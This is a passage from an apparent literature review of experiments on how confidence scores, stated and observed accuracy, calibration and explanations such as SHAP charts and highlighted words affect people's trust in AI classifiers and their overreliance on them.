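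The accuracy figures changed people's choices more than confidence did. Among the groups with the 55% accurate model, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased switching by 5.5 percentage points in the first half. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effects on switching and reported trust. These effects may be larger partly because its two levels differed by 40 points, compared with 30 for stated accuracy and about 25 between the midpoints of the two confidence ranges. But this can't explain why confidence mattered most for belief and least for switching.

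#### Why beliefs changed but choices did not

Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that the belief question was partly responsible. Participants saw a confidence score such as 0.88 and then entered the probability that the prediction was correct, also on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score was an obvious number to start from. They also answered this question after giving their final answer, when the estimate could no longer affect their choice.

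Another possibility is that people switch to the model's answer only when their belief that it is right passes a threshold. Suppose someone who disagrees with the model gives it a 30% chance of being right, and a higher confidence score raises this to 37%. They still have no reason to change their answer.

Rechkemmer and Yin also suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's estimate, so a confidence score affects trust more when it is the only information on the screen. That would explain why earlier studies without accuracy figures found a stronger effect of confidence on trust. The experiment can't confirm this because every group saw a stated accuracy.

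The design may also have weakened the effect of confidence because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Papantonis and Belle, everyone saw both, and a prediction with 95% confidence stands out more after one with 55%. Participants also rated their trust in 20 predictions at once, so the rating could not show whether they trusted some predictions more than others. Confidence scores might therefore still help users choose which of a model's predictions to follow, even when they also see its accuracy.

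### Whether a poor accuracy figure makes confidence count for less

If a poor record makes people doubt confident predictions, high confidence should add less to their trust when the stated accuracy is 60% than when it is 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin could test this directly, as an interaction between confidence and stated accuracy. They found it for belief but for none of the other outcomes. Combining the average effects with the sizes of the interactions gives the approximate effect of high confidence on belief at each level of stated accuracy:

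| Groups | Stated accuracy 60% | Stated accuracy 90% | p for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, model 55% accurate | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.054 |
| First half, model 95% accurate | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.019 |
| Second half, all groups | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.029 |

The effect of confidence on belief was between a third and three-fifths smaller when the stated accuracy was 60%. The evidence is moderate. The study was exploratory, Rechkemmer and Yin tested many interactions, and the bottom row comes from the same people as the two rows above it. But those two rows come from different people and show effects in the same direction.

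For agreement, switching and reported trust, the p-values for this interaction range from 0.29 to 0.999. Confidence had so little effect on these outcomes that a poor accuracy figure could hardly have reduced it. In the salary experiment, the Combined group's reliance also hardly depended on confidence. Papantonis and Belle attribute such results to doubt about the model's record. But in the speed-dating experiment, confidence had little effect on people's choices even when the stated accuracy was 90%, which gave them much less reason for doubt. People may instead have paid less attention to the confidence score once they had another number to go by.

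People were right to discount the high scores but did not discount them enough. Those who saw only scores above 80% and a stated accuracy of 60% had good evidence that the model was overconfident, unlike a user who sees a single prediction. If the model's earlier test cases resembled the new ones, about 60% of its predictions should have been correct, whatever the scores. For people reasoning this way, average belief would have been 30 points higher with a stated accuracy of 90% than with 60%. In the groups with the 55% accurate model, the actual difference was 2.7 points, while higher confidence scores raised belief by 7.2 points.

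### How much weight 20 cases deserve

The effect of stated accuracy also depended on the accuracy people had observed. In the second half, a higher stated accuracy increased switching by about 0.4 standard deviations among people who had seen the model get 95% right, but had almost no effect among those who had seen it get 55% right. This matches the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues.

Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too much on the accuracy they observe, which is based on few cases. The warning is reasonable in general, but 20 cases can be enough to discredit a stated accuracy. A model that is truly 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who reads 90% and then sees 55% (11 of 20) has good reason to conclude that the stated accuracy does not apply to these cases.

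In the second half, the model was right in 80% of cases in every group, while participants' own first answers were right 62.8% of the time. The model was thus right more often when the two disagreed, so people who had lost trust in it missed correct answers it had given them. They were not careless, because the researchers had chosen the first 20 cases so that the model's accuracy would be 55% or 95%.

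The same pattern suggests that showing error rates in the salary experiment probably had only a modest effect, since every participant had already seen the model succeed and fail in 12 practice trials.

### Calibration that users cannot notice

Better calibrated scores might help if people hold back from confident predictions because confidence may not match accuracy. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* by changing a model's calibration while keeping its accuracy at about 80%. They showed 150 people the model's probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted probability that a borrower would repay. Participants saw no accuracy figure, but they learned the outcome after each of 20 cases.

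Recalibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not significantly change people's trust ratings, and their decisions followed the model's probabilities about as closely as before. Participants could hardly have noticed the improvement, because the score of a model that is right 80% of the time typically varies by about 9 points over 20 cases by chance, as much as the error that recalibration removed. With 30 or 35 people for each version of the model, Nizri and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect.

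Decisions did follow the model more closely when Nizri and colleagues exaggerated its calibrated probabilities. They relied on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, which holds that people give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. The theory expresses the weight that people give to a probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 0.71, an estimate from an earlier survey of Americans, people treat a 90% probability as about 79%. Nizri and colleagues therefore adjusted the displayed numbers in the opposite direction, so that people would act on the probability the model had calculated. Trust ratings again stayed the same. Adjusting uncalibrated scores in the same way also made decisions follow the model more closely in the rain experiment, but the improvement was negligible in the loan experiment.

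This method conflicts with showing an error rate. Once a designer raises the high probabilities, the displayed scores are no longer calibrated, and a user who compares them with the model's overall accuracy could reasonably conclude that the model is overconfident.

### Errors that users can see

High confidence can reduce trust when people can spot a model's mistakes for themselves. In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) varied both confidence and accuracy in an online image-classification task where each participant worked with several models. The effect of accuracy depended on confidence. In most comparisons, people had less trust in models with high confidence and low accuracy, performed worse with them and took longer to decide.

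The speed-dating participants, by contrast, believed a highly confident model more even when it was right only 55% of the time. They could not tell which of its predictions were wrong. A related experiment by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, helps explain the difference. Participants had 18 seconds to check 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant less. A squirrel labelled as a cat is an obvious error, so if it has a green border, users can see that the model was wrong and that they got no warning. With a yellow border, they know to check the picture. In a task like this, a model that is wrong a third of the time can still be useful if its confidence is low on the pictures it gets wrong.

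The 130 participants in that experiment all worked with such a model. It mislabelled 5 of the 15 pictures in each round and put a yellow border around every error. Half of the participants saw it mislabel cats and dogs, and the other half saw it mislabel other animals, which it had never learned to classify. The second group felt that they understood better how the model worked (p = 0.039), perhaps because its errors made more sense. They did not rate its performance detectably higher or say they were more willing to rely on it. They made corrections faster but corrected fewer errors.

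## Confidence shown with local explanations, without an error rate

A wrong prediction about a borrower or an employee looks just like a right one, whereas a squirrel labelled as a cat is an obvious mistake. Designers hope that explanations will help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose users follow 80% of a model's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 60%, people rely on the model more but are no better at choosing when to. If it changes them to 85% and 40%, their reliance has become more selective. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it reports results for right and wrong predictions separately.

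### Feature charts compared with confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores and explanations separately, using the income task that the salary experiment later adapted. In their main experiment, 72 people each judged 40 profiles, eight from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants gave their own answer, saw their group's information about the model, and made a final choice. Because participants were not experts, each profile also listed how many people in ten with the same age, occupation and so on earned more than $50,000. The screen never showed the model's overall error rate, but participants learned the true income after every case and, at the end of the practice round, how accurate the model had been on the last ten cases.

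People who saw confidence scores switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. People who saw no scores switched at about the same rate at all confidence levels. Zhang and colleagues tested the difference between these two patterns directly, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Papantonis and Belle did not run such a test on their trust gaps. The scores had the same effect on people who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

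The confidence scores did not make final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, while the model was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, the more accurate source is usually right, so switching to the model's answer was usually the better choice even when the model was only 55% confident. It was reasonable to have little trust in such a prediction, but the participant's own answer was even less likely to be right. At high confidence, people mostly agreed with the model already, so their extra trust changed few answers.

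In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed only nine people a SHAP chart instead of a confidence score, so the experiment did not test what an explanation adds to confidence. They compared these people with nine from the main experiment who had seen confidence scores and nine who had seen only the prediction. The people with charts switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence, and their overall rate did not differ detectably from the prediction-only group's (p = 0.66). Their final answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

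The evidence that confidence scores worked better than charts is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the difference in switching between those two groups. But their overall test of the three groups gave F = 4.17, and with 27 people, no pair of groups can then differ with a p-value below about 0.02. They may have got the smaller value by treating each person's switching rates at the five confidence levels as independent observations.

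Zhang and colleagues suspect that the charts failed because people without training looked only at whether the top features made sense. This is plausible, because to see from a chart that the model has low confidence, a user has to add up the bars on each side and notice that the totals nearly cancel. In two low-confidence charts that they reproduce, the main reason for predicting a high income is that the person is married. This sounds sensible, and it would appear just as often in charts for confident predictions. The charts' failure also makes it less likely that those in the salary experiment worked only by making the confidence score more vivid, though a result from nine people can't rule that out.

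In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test without confidence scores. They assigned 300 people to six groups of 50. Half worked on the census data and half on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Some saw no model, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few features that were enough to determine the model's prediction in that case, whatever the other features were.

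With the census data, seeing a prediction made people more accurate (p < 0.01), and adding the rule made no further detectable difference (p = 0.28). With the COMPAS data, neither detectably improved accuracy. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but the explanations did not significantly improve it. Individual scores in one COMPAS group had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so with 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 3 or 4 points.

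### Explanations added to confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested what explanations add when people already see the model's confidence. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone:

| Task | Cases | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy in pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
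| Judging whether a beer review is positive | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Judging whether a book review is positive | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Answering law-school admission questions | 20 | 65% | 67% |

This design corrects a weakness in earlier research. Bansal and colleagues list eight tasks from previous studies in which explanations had helped people. In all eight, the model alone would have done better than people working with it, so deferring to the model more often would have raised people's accuracy, as with the fake hotel reviews.

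Every group with a model saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the prediction. These were found with LIME, which gives each word a weight much as SHAP does for features. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so one of the researchers adapted short arguments from a preparation book and wrote new ones for the wrong options. These arguments supported the model's answer but did not describe how the model had reached it, so they were not strictly local explanations. Participants learned after each case whether they were right, so they gradually formed an impression of the model's error rate.

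#### Team accuracy

In all three tasks, people who saw predictions with confidence scores were more accurate than either unaided people or the model alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided participants. Adding an explanation of the predicted answer brought no detectable improvement, with accuracy on beer reviews at 88% (p = 0.24). The differences on book reviews (p = 0.22) and law-school questions (p = 0.64) could also be due to chance.

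On beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation of the predicted answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, which the overall averages don't show. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. They report averages with confidence intervals for the two cases but do not formally test this pattern.

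For the beer reviews, it is possible to work out what this means for selectivity. Let r be the share of right recommendations that people follow and w the share of wrong ones. With two possible answers and a model that is right 84% of the time,

team accuracy = 0.84 × r + 0.16 × (1 − w).

If explanations raise both r and w but leave accuracy unchanged, w must have risen 0.84/0.16 times as much as r, or about five times. Flat or slightly lower accuracy therefore suggests that people became less selective. One reason is that r had little room to rise. People reached 89% accuracy with confidence scores alone, which requires following at least 87% of the right recommendations, even if they rejected every wrong one. Explanations could therefore lower accuracy on wrong recommendations much more than they could raise it on right ones.

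On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the model's prediction improved people's accuracy by 5% over confidence alone when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing such obvious errors, participants learned to rely on the model less, despite the persuasive effect of explanations. In their sample of comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 11% of those answering law-school questions.

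#### Explanations that change with the model's confidence

In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both answers led to less overreliance than highlighting only the evidence for the model's answer, but it helped less when the model was right. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed adaptive explanations. When the model's confidence was above its median, about 89% for the reviews, these highlighted only the evidence for the model's answer. When confidence was lower, they also highlighted the evidence for the other answer.

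When the model's confidence was low, people who saw adaptive explanations agreed with it less than people who always saw one-sided explanations, as intended. But team accuracy was not significantly better than with confidence scores alone for beer reviews (p = 0.31), book reviews (p = 0.28) or law-school questions (p = 0.87).

The model's accuracy at each confidence level helps explain why. In each set of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 high-confidence cases and 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases. Since even the low-confidence predictions were right 72% of the time, users who became suspicious of them could gain only by picking out the seven errors. Because each set contained only one high-confidence error, these experiments also provide almost no evidence on how explanations affect trust when a model is confident and wrong.

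For another group, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. More people found these adaptive explanations useful than the automatic ones (53% against 38% for beer reviews, and 50% against 40% for book reviews), but the group's decisions were not significantly more accurate either.

### Loan approval and hiring

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two of their earlier experiments, one on loan approval and one on screening job candidates. They compared people who had seen local explanations with people who had seen global ones, 242 in total. Everyone had also seen the prediction and its confidence. The analysis left out people who had seen no explanation, so it can show which kind helped more but not whether either helped more than no explanation. The paper reports 96 people in the hiring task and 146 in the loan task, but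 these numbers appear to be swapped, because the loan experiment divided 288 people among six groups, and two equal groups would contain 96.

The contrast between local and global explanations is also not always clear. In the hiring experiment, the local explanation listed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and the global one summarised the model's behaviour. In the loan experiment, the local explanation was a SHAP chart and the one labelled global was a rule that applied to the application on the screen, so both were local explanations as normally defined.

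The loan experiment also showed people an error rate. According to its original report, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), every group that saw the model's predictions also saw its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. The experiment cannot show how that figure affected people, because no group saw the predictions without it.

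#### Right predictions

Cau and Spano first examined 1,066 decisions in which the model was right. High confidence nearly tripled the odds that participants were right too (p < 0.001). Local explanations raised the odds by 46% compared with global ones (p = 0.03), and by about the same factor at both levels of confidence. The coefficients imply roughly the following shares of right answers:

| Explanation shown | Low confidence | High confidence |
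|---|---|---|
| Global, or a rule | 49% | 73% |
| Local feature contributions | 59% | 81% |

Cau and Spano conclude that confidence and local explanations together give the most reliable performance when the model is right. But when the model is right about a yes-or-no decision, a person is accurate only if they agree with it. The table therefore shows that confidence scores and local explanations made people agree more. It can't show whether they agreed for good reasons, since someone who follows every prediction would score 100% in these cases.

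#### Wrong predictions made with high confidence

Cau and Spano's combined analysis tested overreliance only on wrong predictions made with low confidence, so it has no result for cases in which the model was confident and wrong. The loan data alone contain two such errors per participant, or about 190 decisions across the two groups. Comparing how often people with each kind of explanation followed these errors would have shown whether the benefit on correct predictions came with more overreliance on confident wrong ones.

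This gap is serious because of how the loan experiment was designed. Each participant judged eight applications in the main session, and confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right. Two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants would have got two right answers from the confident predictions whether they accepted or rejected all four. The practice session had the same mix and revealed the outcomes, but afterwards the odds that participants agreed with a prediction were still 3.4 times as high when it was confident. This may have been reasonable, because eight practice cases are few and the screen said that the model was 83% accurate.

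Cau and Spano calculated the confidence scores from a measure of the model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. A model choosing between two answers should give its preferred answer a probability of at least 50%, so these scores were not probabilities that the prediction was right. According to the combined analysis, the models were calibrated, but according to the original report on the loan experiment, the calibration methods tried there brought no significant improvement.

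That report offers indirect evidence about confident errors. Cau and Spano found no significant interaction between confidence and explanation type in how often people agreed with the model, so there is no sign that SHAP charts made confident predictions especially persuasive, though the test averaged over right and wrong predictions. In an analysis that controlled for whether the model was right, participants were more accurate on high-confidence cases (p < 0.01). They may have followed confident errors less readily than confident right predictions, or the applicants in those cases may have been easier to judge.

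Participants also ranked the information they were given by how much it had mattered to their decisions. The facts about the applicant always came first. The explanation and the information about the model (its prediction, confidence and accuracy) did not differ detectably in rank when the model's confidence was low, but the explanation came last when confidence was high. Papantonis and Belle propose that explanations restore trust in confident predictions by letting people inspect the model's reasons. If so, one would expect people to give those reasons more weight when the model is confident.

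Other experiments report overreliance on confident errors more directly, but they compare kinds of explanation with one another. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Spano and two colleagues, 2023) compared explanations based on similar examples, features and rules in a stock-trading task. According to a later summary by Cau and Spano, people followed confident wrong predictions most when they saw similar examples. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023) also found that examples were the most persuasive style for images and text, even when the model was wrong. Feature charts may therefore carry less risk than examples, but they still carry some. In an income-prediction study by Chen and colleagues, also cited by Cau and Spano, feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when the model was wrong.

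#### Need for cognition

For wrong predictions made with low confidence, Cau and Spano examined need for cognition, a person's liking for effortful thought. They measured it with six questions and split participants into a low and a high group. One might expect reflective people to use an explanation to catch errors, but the opposite happened. The shares of participants who copied the wrong prediction were approximately:

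| Need for cognition | Global explanation, or a rule | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons keep less reflective people from copying the model blindly, while more reflective people study the reasons and persuade themselves to accept them. This could happen, but the evidence is weak, with 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. The percentages also don't match the published coefficients, which imply that between 62% and 81% of participants copied the model in the hiring task. They could match if the analysis included a term for the loan task that the paper doesn't print.

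Earlier results give little support to the idea that need for cognition matters. In the original loan experiment, people with high and low need for cognition who saw explanations did not differ detectably in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47). Cau and Spano (2025) report in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that participants in the hiring experiment who chose to request help were less confident. Differences between people who did and did not use explanations may therefore partly reflect who wanted them. Other traits might matter more. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) used a geography-guessing task and found that the best form of explanation depended on people's openness and experience.

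### More trust or more selective trust

These experiments suggest that feature-based explanations sometimes make people follow a model more, but do not reliably help them choose which predictions to follow. Bansal and colleagues provide the best evidence because they added explanations to confidence scores and looked at both right and wrong recommendations. On two of their three tasks, the explanations also made people agree more with wrong answers.

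Beating the model's accuracy is another sign of selectivity, because it requires rejecting some of the model's errors without rejecting too many correct predictions. In the COMPAS task used by Alufaisan and colleagues, 10 of the 50 people who saw only predictions beat the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. With the census data, the counts were 0 and 1. Counts this small could easily differ by chance, but they provide no evidence that explanations helped people find the model's mistakes.

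Counterfactual explanations may do better. In the loan experiment, they showed one group of users changes to the application that would have reversed the model's prediction. In Cau and Spano's analysis of accuracy, the coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87, and the coefficient for their interaction with right predictions was −0.84. If the analysis treated wrong predictions as the baseline, as is common, counterfactuals clearly improved selectivity. They would have more than doubled the odds of a right answer when the model was wrong (e^0.87 is about 2.4) and had almost no effect when it was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

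This result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis of several kinds of explanation. The baseline group saw no model, so the prediction, confidence score and accuracy figure shown with the counterfactuals may account for part of the effect. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts (p = 0.015), so if the effect is real, the explanations they found clearer were not the ones that helped them most.

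### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. They can argue that people copy a model's mistakes because checking takes effort, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. The clearest example is Fok and Weld's maze with the way out drawn in.

The comments that Bansal and colleagues collected are consistent with this argument. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews said they used them to check the model's reasoning, compared with 2% of those answering law-school questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking an argument about a logic puzzle takes more effort than checking whether a highlighted phrase is really positive. But the two tasks also differed in difficulty, format and the source of the explanations.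 Even on the reviews, few participants said they checked the model's reasoning.

The payments in that study show why people might not bother to check a prediction. Participants earned 5 cents for each correctly judged review, and their total pay averaged $15.77 an hour, or about 0.44 cents a second. Suppose a check would catch every error and people value their time at this rate. When a calibrated model is 60% confident, checking gains 2 cents on average (40% of 5 cents), which is worth between four and five seconds of work. At 95% confidence, it gains a quarter of a cent, or about half a second's pay. Participants took around 17 seconds to judge a review. If an explanation cut the time for a check to three seconds, checking would be worthwhile at 60% confidence but still not at 95%.

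This is a simplification, because participants could also earn a bonus for reaching 90% accuracy overall. It still shows a limit to the argument from easy checking. The more confident the model is, the less a user gains from checking, so users are most likely to miss confident errors. If a mistake costs much more than five cents, as it would for a doctor or a lender, even a slow check of a confident prediction may be worth the effort. But to decide, the user needs to know accurately how often confident predictions are wrong, and an explanation does not provide that.

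An explanation can also save people effort without encouraging them to check the model's answer. About 30% of the people who mentioned using the highlights on reviews said they used them to read faster. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens positively but ends negatively. If the screen highlights only the opening, a hurried reader may stop there and accept the model's wrong answer. Highlighting the ending as well makes the error easier to notice, which may be why two-sided explanations led to less overreliance in the pilot.

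Feature charts for loans and salaries give lay people few easy checks of this kind. Participants in the loan experiment had little experience of loan decisions, and ten people in the group with SHAP charts said they needed to know more about why the attributes had received their weights. A simpler chart would not have solved their problem, because checking is easy only if the explanation points to something they can verify, such as an income figure they could confirm by calling the applicant's employer.

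## Explanations from classifiers that are often wrong

Papantonis and Belle's account implies that a convincing reason for one prediction can outweigh a model's poor record. Two older experiments, from 2019 and 2020, tested this more simply, because participants saw no confidence scores and the error rate varied widely between groups. They used simple classifiers, one for offensive tweets and one for handwritten digits. Most people can spot mistakes in both tasks, but not in predictions about salaries or loans.

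### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to imagine running the social media pages of a company that targets teenagers and young adults. Participants first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive on their own. They then sorted the same tweets again, after being told they were "very similar" ones, with a classifier's label shown for each. Finally, they answered a 19-item questionnaire about their trust in the system. The analysis covers 286 people, about 32 in each of nine groups.

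Depending on their group, participants saw a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate on test data. Papenmeier and colleagues made the 3% classifier by training the best one on reversed labels, so that it called nearly every offensive tweet harmless and nearly every harmless one offensive. Over 15 tweets, the best classifier made at most one mistake, the middle one made three or four, and the worst was wrong almost every time.

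The groups also differed in the explanations they saw. Some saw none, and others saw four words of the tweet highlighted, either the words that had decided the label or words picked at random. These two kinds of highlighting differ in fidelity, meaning how truthfully an explanation represents the model. To check this, Papenmeier and colleagues ran the classifier on only the four highlighted words of each test tweet. It gave its original label at least 97% of the time with the decisive words and between 72% and 77% of the time with random words. Guessing would match the original label about 50% of the time.

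The average trust scores were as follows, with standard deviations of 0.4 or 0.5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Decisive words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust most, and explanations did not raise trust at any level of accuracy. The middle row is closest to a real product with a mediocre record. In that row, people who saw the decisive words trusted the classifier exactly as much as people who saw no explanation. Trust in both groups was 0.4 points lower than among people who saw the best classifier without an explanation. The margin of error for comparing groups of this size is about 0.25 points, so the highlights may have recovered part of the lost trust, but probably not all of it. Random words lowered trust by another 0.4 points, a large effect given how little the scores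 varied.

Highlights of either kind also lowered trust in the best classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people assume a classifier reasons as they do and are disappointed when the highlights show that it relies on statistical patterns. Participants who saw no explanation of the best classifier were also the most confident that they understood it (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 among those shown the decisive words). Similarly, people in the salary experiment who saw only predictions felt that they understood the model.

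Among people who saw the decisive words, trust was nearly the same for the 97% and the 76% classifier (2.7 and 2.6). The explanations had narrowed the gap by lowering trust in the better classifier rather than by making up for the weaker one's record. The narrowing could also be due to chance, since a rough test on the published averages gives a p-value a little under 0.1.

Participants could not observe fidelity directly. They could only judge whether the highlighted words seemed sensible, and random words often do not. A designer who wanted to mislead people would highlight plausible words that played no part in the decision, but Papenmeier and colleagues leave this case to later research. The worst classifier's faithful explanations presumably often looked absurd, such as when an insult was highlighted as the reason for calling a tweet harmless.

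### What participants said and what they did

Because participants sorted each tweet twice, Papenmeier and colleagues could also measure trust by behaviour. They counted how often someone who had been right at first switched to the classifier's wrong label, as a share of the chances to do so:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Decisive words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6% | 36% | 17% |
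| 76% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| 3% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

With the best classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust in the questionnaire but were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. People who saw the words that decided its prediction reported less trust but followed its mistakes much more often.

Papenmeier and colleagues suspect that people reflect on their trust when they fill in a questionnaire but sort tweets without much thought. They cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people agreed to a request more readily if it came with a reason, even an empty one. But if the people sorting tweets had been this inattentive, random words should have swayed them about as much as the decisive ones.

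The numbers are too small to be conclusive. The best classifier made so few mistakes that each group had only about a dozen chances to follow a wrong prediction. Shares of 36% and 6% match 4 out of 11 and 1 out of 17. Papenmeier and colleagues report the difference as significant, but an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, before correcting for the many comparisons among nine groups.

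The middle row is based on many more chances to follow a mistake, roughly 100 per group, and shows no sign that explanations affected how often people did so. People switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one 11% to 13% of the time, but abandoned a right answer only 1% to 5% of the time when the classifier agreed with it, so its errors did mislead some of them. Random words clearly lowered people's stated opinions of this classifier but did not make them less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

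### Handwritten digits and their look-alikes

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) used explanations based on examples. Their neural network correctly classified about 99% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran it several times to collect enough real mistakes, then varied how many each participant saw.

Half of the participants saw each classification beside the three training images the network treated as most similar. For example, a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0 appeared with three zeros that look rather like a 6. The other half saw three unrelated digits with their labels instead, so that both groups had the same amount on screen. Participants rated how correct each classification was, from 1 to 5, then answered eight questions about their trust in the system.

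The first experiment had 165 participants, who saw 30 digits with an error rate of 3%, 30% or 60%. People gave wrong classifications an average rating of 1.82 with look-alikes and 1.62 without them (p < 0.05). Their ratings of right classifications did not differ detectably (4.73 with look-alikes, 4.67 without). The second experiment had 184 participants, who saw 25 digits with an error rate of 4%, 12%, 20% or 28%. Look-alikes again raised the average rating of wrong classifications, from 1.24 to 1.40 (p < 0.01), with no detectable effect on ratings of right ones.

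So people still recognised the mistakes, but judged them slightly less harshly. Ford and colleagues stress that explanations affected only the errors. This may be partly because correct classifications already scored close to the scale's maximum of 5.

Trust depended on the error rate. In the first experiment, it was highest at 3% errors, dropped sharply at 30%, and stayed about the same at 60%. In the second, people who saw 4% errors reported the most confidence in the system and rated its overall correctness higher than any other group did, including the group that saw 12% (three mistakes in 25 digits).

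The tweet experiment suggests that trust does not level off permanently, since it fell from 2.6 with the 76% accurate classifier to 2.0 with the 3% accurate one. The results of both studies are consistent with trust falling steeply at first and more slowly as errors increase. Without explanations, trust fell by 0.4 points over the first three or so additional mistakes in 15 tweets, and by 0.6 over the next eleven.

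Explanations had no detectable effect on trust in either digit experiment. Kenny, Quinn and Keane had earlier found the same pattern at a 20% error rate, and suspected that people considered this rate unacceptable whatever explanation they saw. If so, explanations should have helped when errors were rare, but Ford and colleagues found no sign of this at 3% or 4%. With 23 to 28 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

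People judged each mistake more leniently when the classifier made more of them. In the first experiment, the average rating of a wrong classification was 1.23 at 3% errors, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%, a bigger change than the look-alikes produced. People may have relaxed their standards as they saw more mistakes. Alternatively, some of the additional misclassified images may have been harder to read, since the 3% group saw only one error.

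### Judging one output and trusting a system

Explanations can make people judge an error less harshly without restoring their trust in the system. When a network mislabels a 6 as a 0, seeing three training zeros that resemble the 6 makes the mistake easier to forgive, because the label seems more reasonable for that image. But people rating the system are judging how well it will do on other images, and the similar zeros don't reduce the number of mistakes. They may even be a bad sign, since a network that has learned from zeros like these will probably misread similar sixes in future.

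The sizes of the effects support the same conclusion. Suppose people's opinion of the system is the average of their ratings, with 4.7 for each right classification and 1.6 for each wrong one. The average is then 4.61 at an error rate of 3% and 3.77 at 30%. If explanations raise the rating of each wrong classification to 1.8, the average at 30% errors becomes 3.83, which recovers 0.06 of the 0.84 points lost, or about 7%. The higher ratings of wrong classifications could therefore carry over fully to trust in the system, and an experiment of this size would still not detect the effect.

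This matters for the salary experiment because participants rated their trust in single predictions. Even if the charts raised those ratings, people may have thought no better of the model, and Papantonis and Belle's account allows for this.

A different kind of explanation, one that tells people why a system makes errors, may repair trust in it. Ford and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people used a program to help find camouflaged soldiers in photographs. They began to distrust the program once they thought it was making errors, unless they had learned why such errors occur. This explanation covers the program's mistakes in general, so it can help people predict when it will make another.

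### Seeing errors and reading an error rate

Participants in the tweet and digit experiments found the errors themselves by reading the tweets and digits. They saw neither an error rate nor the right answers. Ford and colleagues excluded four people for failing to notice mistakes that everyone else had noticed. In the salary experiment, people saw the error rates on the screen, but during the main trials they could not tell which predictions were wrong.

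The drop in trust at 30% errors is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a screen displayed an error rate of 30%. Users who see a mistake also see how bad it is, and watching a program confuse a 6 with a 0 may make them doubt its competence more than reading the error rate would. If so, displaying the rate would reduce trust less, and an explanation would have less trust to restore.

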